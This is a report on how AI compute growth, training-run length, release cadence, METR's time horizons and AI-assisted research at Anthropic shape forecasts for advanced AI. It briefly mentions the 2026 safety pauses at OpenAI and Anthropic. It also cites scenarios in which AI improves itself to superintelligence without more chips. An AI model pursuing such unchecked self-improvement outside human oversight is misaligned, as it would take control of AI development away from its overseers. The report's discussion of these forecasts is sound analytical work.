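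### How companies avoided some of the wait

Longer construction times have not yet slowed the growth of AI companies' compute, partly because the companies don't have to wait for a whole site to be finished. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. In Edelman and Ho's table, an investment of that size takes at least two years. But New Carlisle opened in phases, with 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 690,000 by March 2026, so Anthropic could use the first part while builders finished the rest.

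Companies also build at several sites at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are adding 1.43 gigawatts through five data centre projects with different developers. Each developer contributed things that take a long time to obtain, such as permits and a grid connection. A single site with the same total capacity would probably take longer to build.

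The financing of these projects is also evidence that investors don't wait for returns from each stage. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for the data centres, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. The money for the data centres came before construction began. Lenders are paying for the chips in about 16 stages, as the chips arrive, but agreed to the full amount in advance.

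Investors lent money for the chips partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling them, promised to cover some of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack stopped paying. The $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest group of backed loans. Part of the difference is because the lenders without backing are also last in line for repayment. Investors are therefore still cautious about the returns, but suppliers have taken on enough of the risk for building to go ahead. It is uncertain whether they could do the same for projects ten times as large.

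The fastest way to get a large cluster is to rent an existing one. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that this will cost up to $15 billion a year, far above the $30 million at which developers start buying chips in Edelman and Ho's table. Such deals require another company to have built more than it needs, and they move capacity between developers without adding to the total.

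Installing chips has also become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get new hardware working after delivery. By late 2025, it took only weeks. Saving two months makes little difference compared with the time needed to build a new site, but it matters when the building already exists.

### From the end of training to release

Developers rarely say when a model finished training, so there are few examples to compare. OpenAI says in GPT-4's system card that the model finished training in August 2022. The company spent the next seven months testing and improving it before releasing it in March 2023. Elon Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pre-training in early January 2025, and xAI released the model about six weeks later, in mid-February.

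Both periods include post-training, so they are reasonably comparable. Counting post-training as part of the run, as Epoch AI does in its durations, shortens both waits for release. But the two models come from different companies, so the difference between the periods may be due more to how carefully each company tests its models than to any change over time.

For OpenAI's latest flagships, public dates give only the minimum time between a model being far enough along to assess and its release. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company discussed the risks of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra on 7 August. The release began on 3 September, so the gap was at least 27 days. It could be several months, so OpenAI may be no faster at this stage than it was with GPT-4.

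The time between releases is easier to measure. OpenAI's main numbered models have come out closer together since GPT-3.

| Release | Previous release | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 34 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.5 |

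These intervals are not all alike, because OpenAI released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 is a smaller step, an update rather than a new generation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A developer that releases each improvement when it is ready will have shorter intervals than one that saves them for a single large release, even if both progress at the same rate.

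Anthropic now releases models about as often. *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (9to5Mac, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI had tested Fable 5.2 by 17 November, at most 11 weeks later.

The most capable model can therefore lose its lead within weeks. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first on its index. By 29 September, Anthropic's newly released Opus 5.5 was ahead of both. In November, Epoch AI's *Publications* named Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on a different index. The two indices measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single count of how often the lead has changed.

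### Pauses for safety in 2026

Safety problems delayed several projects in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused frontier training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

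| Developer | What it delayed | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Not published |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk settings | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
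| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved by 28 September | Never released |

OpenAI's two pauses of known length total 25 days. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a revised version of the shelved GPT-6.1.

### Faster releases from longer projects

Releases can come closer together while projects get longer, because a developer doesn't have to finish one project before starting the next. The time between two releases depends on when the projects started and on how much longer the second one took:

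time between releases = time between starts + increase in project length

If a developer starts a project every year and each takes three months longer than the one before, its releases will be 15 months apart, whether the projects take two years or five. If it starts projects more often, the releases can be closer together, as in this example.

| Project | Starts in month | Length (months) | Release in month | Months since last release |
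|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 24 | – |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 33 | 51 | 6 |

Each project takes longer, but the time between releases halves. This requires much more money and staff, because all four projects are under way between months 18 and 24. The pattern also can't continue indefinitely, because the projects' start dates are getting closer together and would soon coincide.

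The same thing happens across the industry when several companies build at once. In Epoch AI's data, the record for the largest data centre changed hands seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, or about once every three months. Even Colossus, an unusually fast project, took four months to build.

A finished cluster can also train one model after another, and a pre-trained model can go through several rounds of post-training, each producing a new release. If planning, construction and pre-training take 30 months and each round of post-training takes two, the developer waits 32 months for the first model and can then release an improved version every two months.

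GPT-6.2 Astra probably came from this kind of overlap. OpenAI released it 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but Infobae reported that GPT-6 Astra took 90 to 120 days to train. Unless GPT-6.2 took much less time, OpenAI must have started training it before GPT-6 came out or built it from an existing model.

Frequent releases therefore reveal little about how long the underlying projects take. If construction slowed sharply, developers could still improve their existing models and open sites already under way, so the slowdown might not affect releases for a year or more.

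## What longer schedules do to forecast dates

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster needs a growth rate. If the requirement is R times the compute of today's largest run, and training compute grows by a factor of g a year, then

years until the requirement = ln R / ln g

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a run with 1,000 times today's compute is 4.3 years away. In Epoch AI's trend, longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that annual growth. If runs stop lengthening and nothing replaces that growth, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the same run is 5.4 years away.

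| Compute needed (multiple of today's) | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 20,000 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 million | 8.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |

If training runs stop getting longer, the wait for every target increases by about 26%, which delays the easiest target in the table by 9 months and the hardest by more than two years. The last column uses the recent growth in chip sales across the industry.

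A delay of 13 months for the 1,000-fold target is close to the worst case. If runs start at three months and lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year until they reach Epoch's 8.6-month limit, they add to compute growth for about three years, and the delay is only four months. Developers can also replace the lost growth with bigger clusters, as they did between GPT-4 and Grok 3. Better algorithms shorten the delay too. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level in 2.6 years with lengthening runs and 2.9 years without.

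### When a longer run delays its own result

A longer run can start earlier because it needs a smaller cluster, but it takes longer to finish. In the table, a developer wants 1,000 times the compute of a three-month run on today's cluster, clusters grow 3.6-fold a year, and the developer buys all the chips on the first day of the run. In the last column, algorithms also improve threefold a year, but the developer cannot change the method after training starts.

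| Length of run | Years until it can start | Years until it finishes | Years until it finishes, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 4.9 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 9 months | 4.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 4.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

If algorithms don't improve, training for nine months instead of three makes the model arrive a little over four months earlier. The best training length is about five months when algorithms are improving, and the model then arrives less than three weeks earlier than it would with a three-month run. The length of a single run therefore makes little difference to the date within the range developers are likely to consider.

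Other one-time waits also add a fixed delay. Two more months of safety testing push a release back by two months, however much compute the model needed. Slower growth in compute causes a longer delay because its effect builds up every year, so longer lead times for clusters could matter more than longer runs.

### METR's time horizons

Many recent forecasts start from a trend in model capabilities rather than from a compute requirement. The most widely used is METR's 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. In rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in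 February 2026. It doubled about every six months up to o1 and about every three and a half months after that.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks, increasing from 14 to 31 the number that take people at least eight hours. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the trend became steeper. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses estimates slightly less steep than METR's steepest.

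| Trend | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original analysis, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR's revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times |

The choice of period can shift a forecast date by about a year. A month-long task takes about 167 hours of work, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Models would reach that length around May 2027 with a four-month doubling time, or around May 2028 with a seven-month one.

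The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to pin down its limit. Even if the doubling time is fixed at four months, that interval puts the arrival of month-long tasks anywhere between July 2026 and October 2027. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the expanded set of tasks was already nearly saturated.

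The trend has held up better than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at recent rates. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

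Fithian found a different problem in a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the faster growth since o1, because o1 was already past the 2-to-30-minute range.

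METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

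A model's time horizon is measured in human labour, so a model with a month-long horizon doesn't need a month-long training run, and a longer run doesn't lengthen the horizon by the same proportion. Run length and horizon are connected mainly through the compute a run provides and, in reinforcement learning, through the time each rollout takes.

### What happens if compute slows

Extrapolating the time horizon leaves out the question of what drives it. In November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built a model of the link to compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It has two equations:

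Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

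The horizon then grows at a rate of

γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in training compute with the same algorithms. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which can only happen in this model if γ is constant. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute's, and halving one halves the other. Compute matters twice, because it trains the models and also pays for the experiments that improve the algorithms.

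Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share their training methods. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more text than was ideal for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so with unchanged algorithms, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and two families are not much evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

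That forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because most of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins, as in the arithmetic at the start of this section.

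If returns to compute are falling, as results from the largest models tentatively suggest, the delays grow, and AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

These delays come from a slowdown in a company's total research compute, which depends on the chips it has, not on how long it trains each model. A developer that stops lengthening its runs can still use those chips for experiments or additional models. A ceiling on run length would cut the growth rate of training compute by 21%. If experimental compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth would slow by about 12%, using the paper's rough value of 0.95 for λ/β, and a four-month doubling time would become about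 four and a half months.

The model assumes that new compute improves the horizon immediately, although Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that training takes time. Longer training runs would push the forecast dates later. The model also assumes that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so cheap and abundant AI researchers wouldn't speed it up. It therefore wouldn't apply in a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips.

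*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* makes a simpler calculation, fitting a line directly to METR's task horizons and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It finds that horizons grow fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. With only GPT models, the growth is 3.2-fold, but that fit uses just four data points. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of compute. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

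Whitfill and colleagues' 2.8-fold figure is a better estimate of the effect of compute alone, because it comes from comparing models with the same algorithms. The fivefold figure includes some of the effect of algorithmic progress that happened alongside the growth in compute. It is also based on the sum of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, and the two may affect the horizon differently. This line is therefore an unreliable basis for estimates such as 10³⁵ FLOP for a 100-year task, and the data also include no such task.

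### Current forecasts

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 range from next year to decades away, partly because they concern different events. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is defined roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

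In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The earlier forecasts relied more on compute, and the time horizon needed to automate coding set the requirement. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

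The forecasters at AI Futures had also expected some slowing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update put it at 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's own contribution to research, the forecasters expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to push these dates later.

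In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

Other forecasters think the cost of clusters will slow progress around that time. The forum contributor who treated reinforcement learning as a one-year jump estimates that a five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion, and expects growth to slow further once companies have built sites of that size. If the older trend continues, adding the one-year jump still implies that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2030 to 2032, though not with 80% reliability.

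In the longest forecast here, written for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He estimates that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years, but growth this fast usually slows as an industry gets bigger.

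Erdil also expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. If chip prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, AI systems would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. This forecast is mostly about running models, so the length of a training run hardly affects it.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What the date mainly depends on |
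|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI speeding up research |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | AI speeding up research |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2033, on OpenAI's spending plans | Growth in research compute |
| Forum estimate | Month-long tasks, 50% success | By 2030 to 2032 | Size of clusters |
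| Erdil | All remote work | Median about 2045 | Investment and total running compute |

The two forecasts for month-long tasks use the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. If task length keeps doubling every four months, as it has for more recent models, AI could complete month-long tasks in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. An AI system could also complete month-long programming tasks years before it could do every remote job, so Erdil's date doesn't directly contradict the others.

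### AI-assisted research

Dates may stop following compute if AI takes over much of the research that improves algorithms. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central measurement, a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

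METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues calculate that 80% of an estimated 90% speed-up makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under their previous model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

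That surprise is the main reason their dates moved to 2027, but it is a weak basis for so large a change. When they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. These futures were extreme in the model's original forecast, so if the 1.7-fold figure is too high, the date will be much too early. Simpler extrapolations without the filter give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

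Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models the public can't test. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much.

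The 80% figure faces a more specific objection. Ruling out training compute leaves the compute used for experiments, and a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and research compute speeds it up by 100%. Counting the extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If this is right, part of the speed-up would disappear when research compute grew more slowly, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

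Employees' estimates of their productivity gains look far too high by the same formula. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Twelve times the labour should make software progress nearly four times as fast, even with no extra compute. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

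Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much research AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from skilled programmers who are new to the code, and they can take up to ten times as long as people who know it. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, models would reach a given real-world horizon about 20 months later than the benchmark implies, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, at least at OpenAI.

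Still, AI doesn't have to speed up research very much to make up for a ceiling on run length. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the ceiling lowers the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to 10.7-fold a year. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, progress would need to be only 14% faster to compensate. The lower estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration, with half of it due to AI, would be enough, but the lowest estimate of 1.1-fold would not.

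A broad slowdown in compute would be much harder to offset. If the growth rate of all research compute halved, from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, progress would slow by half in Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, and no amount of AI labour could restore the original pace. In their version that includes researchers, offsetting the slowdown would require the effective research workforce to grow more than eightfold a year instead of 1.6-fold. AI could conceivably supply that growth, but the extra workers would have to find improvements without a matching increase in experiments.

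Faster research also favours shorter runs. If AI made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, the best length in Epoch's simple model would fall to about five and a half months. But AI researchers can't learn the result of a full-scale run before it finishes, and a company can complete at most four three-month runs in sequence each year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.
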